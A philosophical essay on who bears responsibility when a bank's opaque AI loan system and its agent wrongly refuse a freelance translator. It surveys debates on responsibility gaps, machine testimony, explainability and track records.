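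The instrument view seems better supported, mainly because it doesn't depend on contested claims about machine intentions. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* defends a view closer to Nyholm's, because actions that are each ethically correct can combine to produce a wrong result. It proposes first checking whether the collaboration is designed so that each party can monitor the other. That check would help at the loan desk, where the officer assumes the system has detected something and the system doesn't use what she has read. But the bank can examine how it combines the officer's work with the system's output without calling the system a collaborator.

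Neither side of this dispute thinks the machine is responsible. Meeting all of Bratman's conditions for shared intention would not by itself make an agent responsible. For example, a parent and a small child can fully share an intention to rake leaves together, even though the child is too young to blame.

### Several people and one system

Nyholm offers five questions for identifying which people are most responsible for an automated car. They also apply fairly easily to the loan system.

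| Question | Answer for the loan system |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The officer for each file, her manager for the lending desk |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The officer can overrule one recommendation; the bank can withdraw the system |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The bank's wish to avoid defaults, as the developer built it into the model |
| Who is best placed to observe what it does? | The bank, which has the records of all its applications |
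| Who understands roughly how it works? | The developer |

Another objection to Nyholm is that the answers point to different parties. He acknowledges this difficulty. When a car company monitors and updates a car it has sold, the owner decides where to go and the company decides how the car gets there. He suggests also looking at ownership and people's roles, but he doesn't try to settle who is most responsible.

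Critics reply that the car is then part of two collaborations, whose human members are on different teams and may want different things. The company may also have bought parts of the software from other groups. Even with a full list of the people involved, we might not know how much each should answer for. If we spread the blame thinly, nobody may get a share that matches the harm, but deciding in advance that senior managers will always take the blame may hold them responsible for something no one could have foreseen.

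This is a problem for the instrument view too, because the developer, the bank and the officer all supply or use the same instrument. Assigning responsibility to the "human side" still leaves open which of them is responsible for what. The problem is less convincing as a reason to think that responsibility disappears, because the worry that each party's share is too small assumes a fixed total. The bank may be fully to blame for buying a system without asking about its training records even if the developer is also fully to blame for not mentioning them.

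### Colleagues and products

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the word "collaboration" for work with AI, partly on political grounds. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a notice about their paper from CASSIS at the University of Bonn, summarises their argument that collaborators have, or behave as if they have, similar status and are capable of comparable forms of intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. An AI system is in a relationship of *heteronomy* to people, meaning that it works towards ends that others set. It may have a lot of freedom over the means, but a person, for most workers the employer, always chooses the ends, and that person's interests may conflict with those of the people who work with the system. Evans, Robbins and Bryson therefore describe workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital, not of labour.

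Requiring similar status for collaboration seems too strict, since it would exclude the parent and child with the leaves. But the political point doesn't depend on that requirement. Suppose the bank sets its agent to keep the average application under ten minutes. An officer who sees the agent as a colleague may take "shall we move on?" as friendly advice, when it serves the bank's target, which may be bad for her and the translator.

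Nyholm and Smids (2020), in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?*, are more relaxed about such language. They note that some soldiers have given "fallen" military robots funerals and medals, and ask whether the soldiers are mistaken. They answer that robots can meet many of the behavioural criteria for a good colleague. The Ethics Blog (2020) paraphrases their list, which includes working well with others towards goals, being reliable, treating people respectfully and keeping work pleasant with some conversation. Nyholm and Smids argue that it is easier to be a good colleague than a good friend or partner because we care less about our colleagues' inner lives.

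Pär Segerdahl, who wrote the post, is uneasy about how well this fits modern work. He recalls a grocery manager whose job advertisement asked for staff who "like people", in quotation marks. Employers already hire for the outward behaviour of liking people, so they can easily specify it for robots, but people may forget the quotation marks and mistake the behaviour for real liking.

Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues*, reply that good colleagues provide more than this behaviour, including solidarity, recognition, emotional support, appreciation, shared experience and shared achievement. An AI system might contribute fully to the last of these, since people can achieve things with it that they couldn't before. It falls short on the others because it has no inner life, no robust autonomy and no equal moral standing. Solidarity, for instance,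 often involves putting one's own interests aside for someone else, and a system with no projects of its own has few interests to put aside.

By 2024 Nyholm was suggesting that robots might be good colleagues only to a certain degree, perhaps a very limited one. Bieber and Unruh say this is compatible with their argument, but they think AI systems have hard limits, unlike human colleagues, whose abilities vary.

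Their point about solidarity also applies to owning up to mistakes. Suppose the officer's manager asks who entered the translator's income as twelve monthly figures. A human colleague who said "that was me" would risk her reputation and perhaps her job to spare the officer. The loan agent gives up nothing by saying the same thing, though the manager might find its answer useful for tracing the error.

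### Could the system itself be to blame?

Carissa Véliz's *Moral zombies* describes moral functionalism, the view that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. On this view, a system is a moral agent if it responds appropriately to moral reasons, tries to minimise harm and changes its behaviour after criticism. Functionalists can point to the debate about intelligence as a precedent. Philosophers used to argue a great deal about whether a computer that follows rules really understands anything, but people now seem content if it does what they ask.

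Véliz first replies that we may never build a system that fully matches a human moral agent. That is a prediction about engineering, and it gives no reason to exempt a system that did match one. Bieber and Unruh cite her more direct argument that algorithms cannot morally assess the objective people made them for and change their behaviour accordingly. This is clearly true of the scoring model. It is less obvious for an agent that runs on a language model, because the agent can write a decent critique of the bank's lending policy and may decline to follow an instruction. The disagreement is about whether the agent is assessing the policy or only reproducing the way people assess policies.

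Other defenders of machine responsibility set a lower standard. According to *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders equate moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects, which an entity has if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The paper objects that this gives "responsibility" a weaker meaning without explaining why anyone should accept it. The loan agent might well count as responsible under this definition, but the translator still wouldn't know whether it makes sense to resent the agent.

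*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises two other proposals. Daniel Tigard suggests that certain machines might properly bear certain kinds of responsibility. He also thinks much of the worry about responsibility gaps is confused. In his view, if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target, we were wrong to demand a responsible party. Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents and would give them a certain form of moral and legal responsibility.

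Corporations are the familiar example of a group agent, and List's comparison of AI to them has some force. The translator can blame the bank itself, not just the people who work there. The bank has no experiences beyond those of its staff, so if it can be blameworthy, perhaps an entity doesn't need consciousness to be responsible. But a bank is made of people who understand what it means to treat an applicant unfairly, can feel ashamed of it, and can vote to change the policy. It also has money to compensate the translator. The loan agent has no such people and no money. The comparison therefore shows that a responsible party need not be a single human being, but not that it can do without human understanding.

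The most serious difficulty for machine responsibility is whether a machine can understand moral principles. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* uses the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. She isn't morally responsible, because she can't base her decisions on moral principles. An AI agent, unlike her, can recite the principles, so a better test might be whether it applies them unprompted. For example, if the officer corrects the translator's file and the agent agrees that the treatment was unfair, the test is whether it then notices that it is doing the same thing to a seasonal worker. A functionalist would count consistent success as moral understanding. A sceptic would say it shows only that the agent sorts cases reliably, and behaviour alone may not settle which of them is right.

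Many people also think that blaming a machine is pointless. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* reports the common view that praise and blame would mean nothing to it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, connect this with punishment, which they say involves suffering, unlike rehabilitation. If the developer retrains the model after the translator complains, he has repaired it rather than punished it. That seems right, but it rules out only punishment, which is one part of responsibility. The translator may want an honest answer and an acknowledgement that the refusal was wrong more than she wants anyone to suffer.

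A third argument is that only conscious beings can be morally responsible. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* reports that Mario Verdicchio and Andrea Perin base human moral agency on a combination of autonomy and sentience, and that no current AI system counts as sentient. Sparrow and Flenady make a more unusual version of the argument. They think a being can be responsible only if we could imagine it feeling remorse, and that we use faces and voices to tell remorse from mere irritation at being caught, which we can't do with something like a filing cabinet.

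Sparrow and Flenady's version relies heavily on the body. But we believe in the remorse of people whose faces are paralysed, and we sometimes believe remorse expressed in a letter, though perhaps only because we already know what sort of being wrote the letter. They admit that this part of their argument is controversial and say that the rest doesn't depend on it.

The case against holding the scoring model responsible is overwhelming, because it meets none of the proposed conditions for responsibility, except perhaps Floridi and Sanders's. The case against holding the loan agent responsible is strong but depends on disputed views about understanding and consciousness. A bank shouldn't count on those disputes being resolved in its favor, and it would remain responsible for its own choices either way.

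### Can a machine give its word?

Most people in this debate accept that machines are not moral agents. Sparrow and Flenady argue that if a machine can't answer for what it does, it can't answer for what it says either, so its statements are not testimony. They say few have noticed this consequence.

They take their account of assertion from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He thinks that asserting something means making a commitment that others can challenge. Someone who claims that an object is wholly copper should also accept that it conducts electricity, deny that it is wholly aluminium, and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving doesn't really understand what she is saying. Asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and machines can't be responsible for actions, so they can't assert anything.

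Brandom gives the example of a trained parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we could from a photocell. But the parrot isn't committed to what follows from this, such as that the thing is coloured, and we can't ask it to defend its claim.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. We rarely notice this because someone, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine before we encounter it. A person can vouch responsibly without fully understanding the machine, and Sparrow and Flenady allow that a record of reliable performance may sometimes be enough. But if someone challenges her, "the machine said so" is at best an excuse, not a justification.

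"Worthless" seems too strong, given what Brandom says about the parrot. If the loan agent has been right about missed payments hundreds of times, its report that the translator missed one gives the officer some reason to check. Sparrow and Flenady can reply that she is then relying on her own judgement of its record, for which she is responsible. That is fair, but then the output was not worthless. The officer does lack someone to whom she can refer a challenge. If a human colleague had told her about the missed payment, she could pass him the translator's questions and expect him to defend his claim or withdraw it.

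The step from moral responsibility to assertion is also open to question. When a four-year-old says where it hurts, adults rely on her word and treat her as telling them something, although she is not yet a fully responsible agent. Answering for a claim may require only some of the abilities that moral responsibility requires, such as giving reasons for the claim and withdrawing it when those reasons fail. A defender of the step could reply that a four-year-old already has a small share of responsibility, since we tell her off for lying. In that case, both responsibility and testimony come in degrees, and we would have to find out how much of each a given machine is capable of.

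Sparrow and Flenady anticipate that machines will get better at tracing what follows from a claim. In a footnote they grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that whatever is red is coloured, but they object that it can't stop when a light turns red and that nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to. The first objection won't hold for long, because Nyholm's automated cars already follow traffic rules, and an agent that finds an error in a file can act on it by stopping the letter. The second objection remains, so the argument depends on the premise it started from, that machines cannot be responsible. Someone who rejects that premise for Tigard's or List's reasons can also reject the conclusion.

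Some philosophers think AI outputs have ordinary meaning. Sparrow and Flenady mention a book by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that takes this view, but they don't try to answer it. They may not need to, because a sentence like "The applicant missed a payment in March" can be meaningful, and true or false, without anyone having asserted it.

The idea of vouching is useful at the loan desk even if the full argument fails. When the agent drafts a letter that gives uneven income as the reason for refusal, someone has to vouch for that reason before the translator can hold the bank to it. Sparrow and Flenady say that a person who vouches for a machine should usually have some way of assessing whether it is working properly. The officer has ten minutes and cannot see the model's reasons, so she is badly placed to do that. If the bank treats her signature as vouching for the agent, it makes her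 answer for a claim she could not check.

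## Does opacity take responsibility away from the human?

The loan officer could not check the grounds for the refusal she signed, so she may not be to blame for it. The bank's managers and the developer didn't know about the fault either, so perhaps nobody is to blame, and the translator can hold no one to account for the injustice she suffered. Philosophers who write about responsibility gaps disagree about whether opacity has this effect.

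### Matthias's argument

The debate began in 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, asked who is responsible for machines that learn. He starts with a candle. Someone who uses one properly and burns down his house is responsible, because people know how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For complicated machines, the operating manual replaces this common knowledge by specifying how the machine will behave. This gives the operator control, and she accepts responsibility for the machine by switching it on.

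Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the traffic in the building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. In outline, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
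2. She has enough control only if she knows the relevant facts, including roughly how the machine will behave, and can choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything they do.
4. Therefore nobody has enough control over some of what these machines do, and nobody is responsible for it.

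The first premise is the control condition. The second is that knowledge is part of control, and the third is that people lack this knowledge. Matthias describes the result as a loss of control, but in his argument people lose control because they can no longer predict the machine's behavior.

The loan system doesn't fit the third premise as it stands, because the developer trained it once, it doesn't learn at the bank, and the officer can overrule it every time. But Matthias also gives a reason for ignorance that does apply. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so people can test its behaviour but can't look up the information in it or see what is missing. In this case, the system had learned from too few self-employed borrowers.

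Matthias considered having a human expert verify each output but dismissed the idea in a footnote. His example is a program that detects lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If every machine could have a controlling expert, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. In lending and medicine, however, institutions often give the machine to an expert, and whether she closes the responsibility gap depends on what she can know.

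### Why the person in the loop might need reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a human in the loop can often close the responsibility gap, provided she gets an explanation. They give two reasons for wanting a person to be responsible. The first is that people who can be blamed have an incentive to take care. The second concerns justice. They compare a job applicant rejected by a biased system with the victim of a natural disaster. Both suffer harm, but people set up and used the system, so the applicant can reasonably want someone to own up and apologise.

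They then argue that the best candidate for responsibility is often the person who makes the final decision. If the bank let the system decide alone, its managers and the developer could be responsible only indirectly, through some earlier fault that led to the refusal. There may be no such fault, since even a well-tested system that is the best anyone could have built can go wrong when unusual features combine. When many people contribute, it is also hard to establish who did what. A person who receives the recommendation and can reject it is at least easy to identify. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a self-driving car that has no time to hand over to a driver and explain the situation.

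But a decision-maker who is easy to identify is blameworthy only if she also meets the epistemic condition. Baum and colleagues apply this condition to actions *under a description*, as in the treadmill example. The officer is responsible for refusing the translator's application, but not directly responsible for turning away a qualified person over irregular income, because she was in no position to know she was doing so.

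An explanation could help a human decision-maker judge whether to trust an AI system's recommendation. In Baum and colleagues' main example, a hiring system recommends against April, a Black applicant, and a manager named Herbert makes the decision. If the system's explanation mentions April's university, hobbies and postcode, the combination should make Herbert suspect racial bias, even though the explanation doesn't mention race. He can then check how the system rates otherwise similar candidates.

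This example also shows a weakness in the argument. The explanation only puts Herbert in a position to know that he may well be discriminating if he goes ahead, not that he would be. Baum and colleagues count this as real progress towards meeting the condition. Yet in a fuller version of the case, Herbert already knows that such systems can have hidden biases. If a strong suspicion can make him blameworthy for going ahead, a weaker one could presumably make him blameworthy to a lesser degree. Opacity would then reduce his blame without always removing it, and the size of the reduction would depend on what he had heard about similar systems.

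### When the officer and the system disagree

Baum and colleagues argue mostly from a case in which the human and the system disagree. Herbert has gone through the applications himself and thinks April is among the best three, but the system leaves her out. His reasons are good but not conclusive, and a trustworthy body has told him that the system is reliable. He can't tell whether the system is biased or has found a pattern he missed, such as that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs.

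The loan officer faces the same problem, since she would have approved the translator's loan without the recommendation. The system was wrong, but for all she knew, it could have found that freelancers with one main client often default when that client leaves. Whether she can justify her decision depends on which way she decides and whether she has the system's reasons.

| | Without the system's reasons | With the system's reasons |
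|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | She can cite its general record, but nothing about the translator | She can cite the reason, if it holds up against the file |
| **She overrules it** | She can cite the file and the lending policy, but can't rule out that the system found something | She can cite the file and explain why the system's reason fails |

According to Baum and colleagues, both choices in the left-hand column are arbitrary. The officer can't weigh reasons that she can't see, so she can't tell which decision serves her goal. They add that an officer with a bad goal, such as damaging the bank, wouldn't know whether to approve or refuse either. They conclude that the officer isn't directly responsible for either decision.

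It is hard to accept that an officer who overrules the system decides arbitrarily. She can point to the tax returns and to a policy that the translator satisfies, which are the grounds the bank asked her to use. If the translator later defaulted, the officer would have made a reasonable mistake. An officer who follows the system has less to justify her decision with, unless the system's record is itself a good enough reason. Mishra argues in *Black-box AI in Medicine* that accountable use of such systems doesn't require explanations.

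Baum and colleagues also argue that there is little point in combining a person with a system that doesn't explain its recommendations. In their view, when the two agree, the recommendation adds nothing, and when they disagree and the person's own reasons aren't conclusive, an unexplained recommendation undermines her responsibility. But an unexplained warning can be useful simply because it prompts the officer to reread the file. If she finds a missed payment, she has a reason of her own and no longer needs the system's. She may not find it in ten minutes, so the damage that opacity does depends partly on how the bank organises her day.

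The kind of explanation also matters. Baum and colleagues recommend *reason explanations*, which state what information counted for and against the system's recommendation, and how heavily. The explanation should give the information the system actually relied on, even if it was false or irrelevant, so that the officer can find mistakes. Calling this information the system's "reasons" doesn't imply that the system is aware of anything.

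With such an explanation, the officer can work out why her assessment differs from the system's. If someone entered the translator's income wrongly, the difference comes from a factual error, which she can correct. If the figures are right but the system treats uneven months as a sign of default, the question is how to interpret the figures. She can then consider whether uneven months are a bad sign in a translator, who gets paid when she finishes a job.

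Other explanations help less. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have changed the result, for example that the system would have recommended approval if the translator's income had been steady. It doesn't show whether the uneven income counted against her directly or only stopped the system from counting her yearly total in her favour. A tax return confirming the total might settle the matter in the second case but not in the first, where the officer would have to decide whether the system's reason was good.

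Complex models don't produce a list of reasons, so someone has to construct one. Baum and colleagues suggest adapting the technique of building a simpler model that imitates the complex one for similar cases, then explaining the simpler model. They admit that this is an approximation, but point out that the reasons people give for their own actions are often approximations too.

If the officer sees that the system objected to uneven deposits, recognises that this is a poor reason, and still refuses because she doesn't want to write a note, she is to blame for something that opacity would have partly excused. She therefore has a motive not to look. But if she could have opened an explanation with one click and chose not to, her ignorance is her own doing and excuses her much less.

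### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Philosophers call it *tracing* when blame carries over from an earlier choice, as it seemed to when John threw away the booklet about the treadmill button. Perhaps people who knowingly rely on an opaque system are in a similar position.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) tests this idea with the case of a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the AI, he would have stood by his own judgement.

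The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whose view Lang and colleagues discuss, would hold whoever chose to delegate the task responsible. If a hospital uses software to run a weighted lottery for scarce resources, its staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board. Lang and colleagues reply that the hospital had already decided how to allocate the resources and delegated only the random draw, whereas the radiologist was still trying to find out what was wrong with the patient. If he knew that the AI was more accurate and had no way to discover why they disagreed, it is unclear what else he should have done.

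Lang and colleagues do think that the clinician and his hospital chose their ignorance in one respect. They borrow Holly Smith's term *benighting act* for an act by which someone culpably worsens their own knowledge. Adopting a black-box system worsens clinicians' grasp of why they reach a diagnosis, while rejecting it leaves them with the ordinary errors and biases of human judgement. Lang and colleagues infer that clinicians will be culpably ignorant of something either way. That doesn't follow, because if every option leaves a clinician ignorant of something and he carefully picks the one that is best for patients, he has chosen to be ignorant but hasn't obviously done anything culpable.

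Babushkina, in a paper on AI and the reasons to believe, is stricter with users. She argues that deciding responsibly with AI includes an obligation to evaluate one's reasons. Users who rely on AI remain free and can get relevant information, unlike someone acting with a gun to their head. They may therefore be to blame if their own knowledge deteriorates, unless someone has deceived or forced them.

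This works well for a self-employed mortgage adviser who buys an opaque scoring tool to save time. He chose the tool himself, could have managed without it without much difficulty, and could foresee that it might score unusual clients wrongly. If he had no better reason for taking that risk than convenience, he can't excuse a bad recommendation by saying he didn't know how the tool worked.

The loan officer made no such choice. The bank bought the system, her manager set the ten-minute limit, and both were in place before the translator applied. To avoid relying on the system, the officer would have had to write dozens of notes, miss her targets or find another job. Nobody forced or deceived her in Babushkina's sense, so she doesn't escape blame entirely. If she had noticed several odd refusals of freelancers and said nothing, she could easily have done more. But resisting was hard enough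 that tracing gives only weak grounds for holding her responsible.

Responsibility is easier to assign to the bank. The bank could foresee that a model it couldn't inspect might treat some type of applicant badly without anyone noticing. Baum and colleagues would object that nobody at the bank could foresee the mistake, but that is true only of this particular refusal. The bank could also have tested its system on self-employed people, since applicants state their occupation on the form. Baum and colleagues point out that testing for bias is difficult when developers have no data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, which is a serious problem in hiring but would not have prevented this test.

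Responsibility can't be traced to an earlier fault if the bank did everything that anyone could reasonably expect, because there was no such fault. For example, the bank might have asked about the training records, tested the system on every group it could identify, and given officers enough time, yet still refused a qualified applicant because of a combination of features nobody had thought of.

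### Agreeing to take responsibility

For such cases, Lang and colleagues propose that people take on responsibility they don't strictly deserve. John Danaher had used the term *responsibilisation* for facing a painful choice and accepting responsibility for it. Lang and colleagues extend it to mistakes made with black-box healthcare AI and divide the responsibility among several parties so that no one has to take all of it.

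Lang and colleagues distinguish four responsibility gaps. Two concern the future. Someone should anticipate where the system will fail, and someone should be able to explain its recommendations to patients. The third concerns accounting for harm that has already happened. The fourth, correcting the system so that the error doesn't recur, concerns both the past and the future, because correction is owed to the person who was harmed and also protects future patients. They would make developers responsible for anticipation and correction, and clinicians and hospitals responsible for explanation and accounting for past harm.

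The radiologist might tell the patient or the family that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty as the patient's doctor. The hospital might help with the costs even if it doesn't regard the error as malpractice. The developers would study the error and try to improve the system.

To explain why anyone should accept this burden, Lang and colleagues rely on Shlomo Cohen's idea of *forced supererogation*. Ordinarily, people can do the decent minimum without being heroes. In Cohen's cases, the only options are to accept a burden, which is especially praiseworthy, or to decline it, which is wrong but not blameworthy. Lang and colleagues think declining is wrong here because everyone involved knowingly accepted a system that would sometimes fail in ways they couldn't explain. They also worry about the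 effect on the professions, since clinicians who never take responsibility for these errors may start to approve the AI's output without checking it.

The proposal is useful because it settles in advance who must act if something goes wrong. The bank and the developer could agree that the bank will review any refusal an applicant disputes and compensate people it wrongly refused, while the developer investigates the cause. The translator would then know where to go. Lang and colleagues make the proposal only for medicine, but suggest it might work elsewhere if the organisations involved have a clear structure.

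Lang and colleagues use the principle that someone ought to do a thing only if they can to identify responsibility gaps. By the same principle, a hospital can't acquire a duty to explain a diagnosis that nobody can explain. It can commit to being honest about using an opaque system and to describing how well the system performs, but the patient still won't learn the reason for the diagnosis.

An employer can also misuse voluntary responsibility. If the bank's contracts require loan officers to apologise for the system's errors, the officers aren't volunteering, and the bank would be assigning the unpleasant part of its own responsibility to junior staff.

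### Too much responsibility

A common objection to proposals like this is that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener had earlier defended the power to take responsibility by declaration, and Lang and colleagues draw on that work. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he replied to the objection by arguing that when AI causes harm, many people are responsible from the start.

Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, and he gives a sufficient condition for it. A person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. He illustrates this with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents, and this driver caused one, so the child's parents can demand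 an answer from him. "I did my best, and it was beyond my control" may be enough, but the driver would insult them if he walked away and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it requires. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't do it should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Kiener thinks the driver's obligation to prevent accidents similarly becomes an obligation to answer for the one that happened. He offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. Others disagree, including David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which excludes the blameless driver.

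The condition covers many people when applied to AI. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are any testers, regulators and other designers who contributed. Kiener holds that one person's answerability doesn't cancel another's, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer and be the right person to ask first.

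By this standard, the loan officer, her manager, the bank and the developer all have to answer to the translator. Opacity doesn't release any of them, because the officer can give an honest account of her own part without explaining the model. Unlike the driver, who can't undo the child's death, the bank can also do something better than apologize. It can look at the application again, which in Gardner's terms is probably the next best thing to having decided it correctly.

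Kiener thinks the real difficulty is what to do with so much responsibility. Holding everyone answerable would be impractical, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. His partial solution is that people can volunteer to be answerable, so that others can hold them to it without injustice. He doesn't offer a general scheme for allocating responsibility.

The dilemma may be less severe at a bank than on a road. The translator needs someone who can reopen her case and who will put her questions to the others, not a meeting with every engineer. Giving that job to the party with the records and the power to change the decision isn't arbitrary, as it would be to single out the officer because her name is on the letter. A party that can answer for the rest is harder to find in longer chains of suppliers, where the developer has built on another company's model and data.

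Kiener expects the objection that blame is still missing, and he responds by asking why anyone would also need to be blameworthy if everyone involved answers properly. Blame is appropriate if an investigation reveals a fault, but he sees no reason to insist on it beforehand. Baum and colleagues would say that April needs more than answers, because she should be able to resent somebody for what happened. That seems right if somebody wronged her through carelessness or prejudice. If nobody did, it is sad that she has no one to resent, but her need doesn't make it appropriate to resent anyone.

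### Doubts about whether gaps exist or matter

Kiener observes that anyone who says there is a responsibility gap is claiming both that responsibility is absent and that it is needed. Nobody speaks of a responsibility gap in the movements of the planets, because responsibility is absent there but not needed. Sceptics about such gaps can deny either claim.

Lang and colleagues describe one kind of denial that appeals to accepted standards. A factory may be allowed to deliver a batch with 2.5% defective goods, and one could similarly argue that a diagnostic system's errors are tolerable if it is right 97.5% of the time. Others add that opacity is nothing new, since doctors often can't fully explain their own impressions or how some drugs work. Lang and colleagues answer that the appeal to standards assumes, without showing, that meeting the standard makes the outcome morally acceptable. An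 error rate can also hide who suffers the errors. If most of the bank's wrongful refusals fall on self-employed people, the total may look fine to everyone else.

Daniel Tigard thinks we are wrong to demand a responsible party when we can't trace the harm to anyone. When an organisation has bought the AI, we can often trace the harm, as the bank's case suggests. When we can't, people may still owe the victim an answer and a remedy, even if none of them deserves blame.

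According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. Champagne replies that a gap that troubles no one makes no sense, given what "responsibility" and "gap" mean. This may be a fair complaint about the word, but Königs could call the same situation an absence of blame and ask again why it is bad. Baum and colleagues' two reasons, incentives and justice, are better answers. Baum and colleagues still accept that a gap may be tolerable where an automated system is much safer, or where those affected are compensated for having no one to hold responsible.

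*Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. The lorry driver example partly supports this, since people caused blameless harm long before AI. But a bank that replaces explained decisions with unexplained ones does change something, because its staff then know less about what they are doing.

Danaher goes furthest, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and making them is a heavy burden. People may tell themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the choice to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each response has drawbacks. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden to them, but a machine doesn't suffer under it.

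Suppose the bank's hardship fund can help only one of two equally desperate families. An officer who has to choose may feel for years that she abandoned the other family, so it might be kinder to let a machine pick. This reasoning doesn't apply to the translator, because refusing her wasn't tragic. There was a right answer and the bank missed it. The benefit Danaher describes also doesn't depend on opacity, since an open lottery would spare the officer just as well and the families could see that it was fair. Banks might also start to describe ordinary decisions as tragic to avoid responsibility for them.

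### What opacity leaves in place

Part of this disagreement arises because the term "responsibility gap" covers several problems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, and Baum and colleagues note that the gap they discuss largely matches only one of these, the gap in culpability. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

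Opacity most clearly weakens the case for blaming the human directly for the particular wrong. The officer could have approved the loan, but she couldn't see that she was refusing it for a bad reason, and that largely excuses her. How much it excuses her depends on what she suspected and how hard it would have been to find out.

Even when an AI's reasoning is opaque, people can still largely be blamed for their earlier choices, and most of that blame falls on those who chose the system and set the conditions for using it. The officer also keeps her role on paper and still answers to the translator, but she can fairly criticise the bank for giving her a duty she can't perform in ten minutes.

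The translator can still demand an account from everyone involved, so answerability survives in that sense, but opacity leaves those accounts incomplete. The officer can describe how she decided, and the bank can describe how it chose and tested the system, but neither can tell the translator why the system recommended refusal. If the bank reviews the translator's file and approves the loan, she gets the right decision without learning what was wrong with the first one, and the next freelancer who applies may get the same refusal.

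## Can a good track record replace an explanation?

An officer who follows an unexplained recommendation can still cite the system's record of 94 correct predictions in 100. Some philosophers think responsible use requires evidence that a system is reliable but doesn't require understanding its reasoning. Most of them write about medicine, where people have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

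### Medicine without mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London compares medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load because they know the relevant causes well. Doctors often lack this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that they were wrong.

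London's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so explanations of why a treatment or diagnosis is right are often missing or wrong.
2. Careful testing can show that something works even if nobody can explain it.
3. Choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it harms patients, unless it brings some benefit that makes up for the harm.
4. Therefore medicine should not require every AI system to be explainable. It should require good evidence that each system is accurate and useful in practice.

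Lithium isn't a perfect parallel for the loan system, because a psychiatrist who doesn't know how lithium works still knows why she is prescribing it to this patient, who has a disorder that it helped in trials. If he also has a kidney disease that the trial patients didn't have, she can see the difference. The officer doesn't know which part of the translator's file produced the score, or whether the training records included people like her. London could reply that doctors often treat patients who differ from those in the trials, and that they adjust using judgement that nobody else can inspect. That is true, but the fact that doctors accept this uncertainty doesn't show that it is harmless.

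He also discusses a case from the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models, but it rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. The rating was sound as a forecast of deaths under existing practice, but using it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. A track record covers only one particular task, so someone has to notice when the task changes. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight it gave to asthma.

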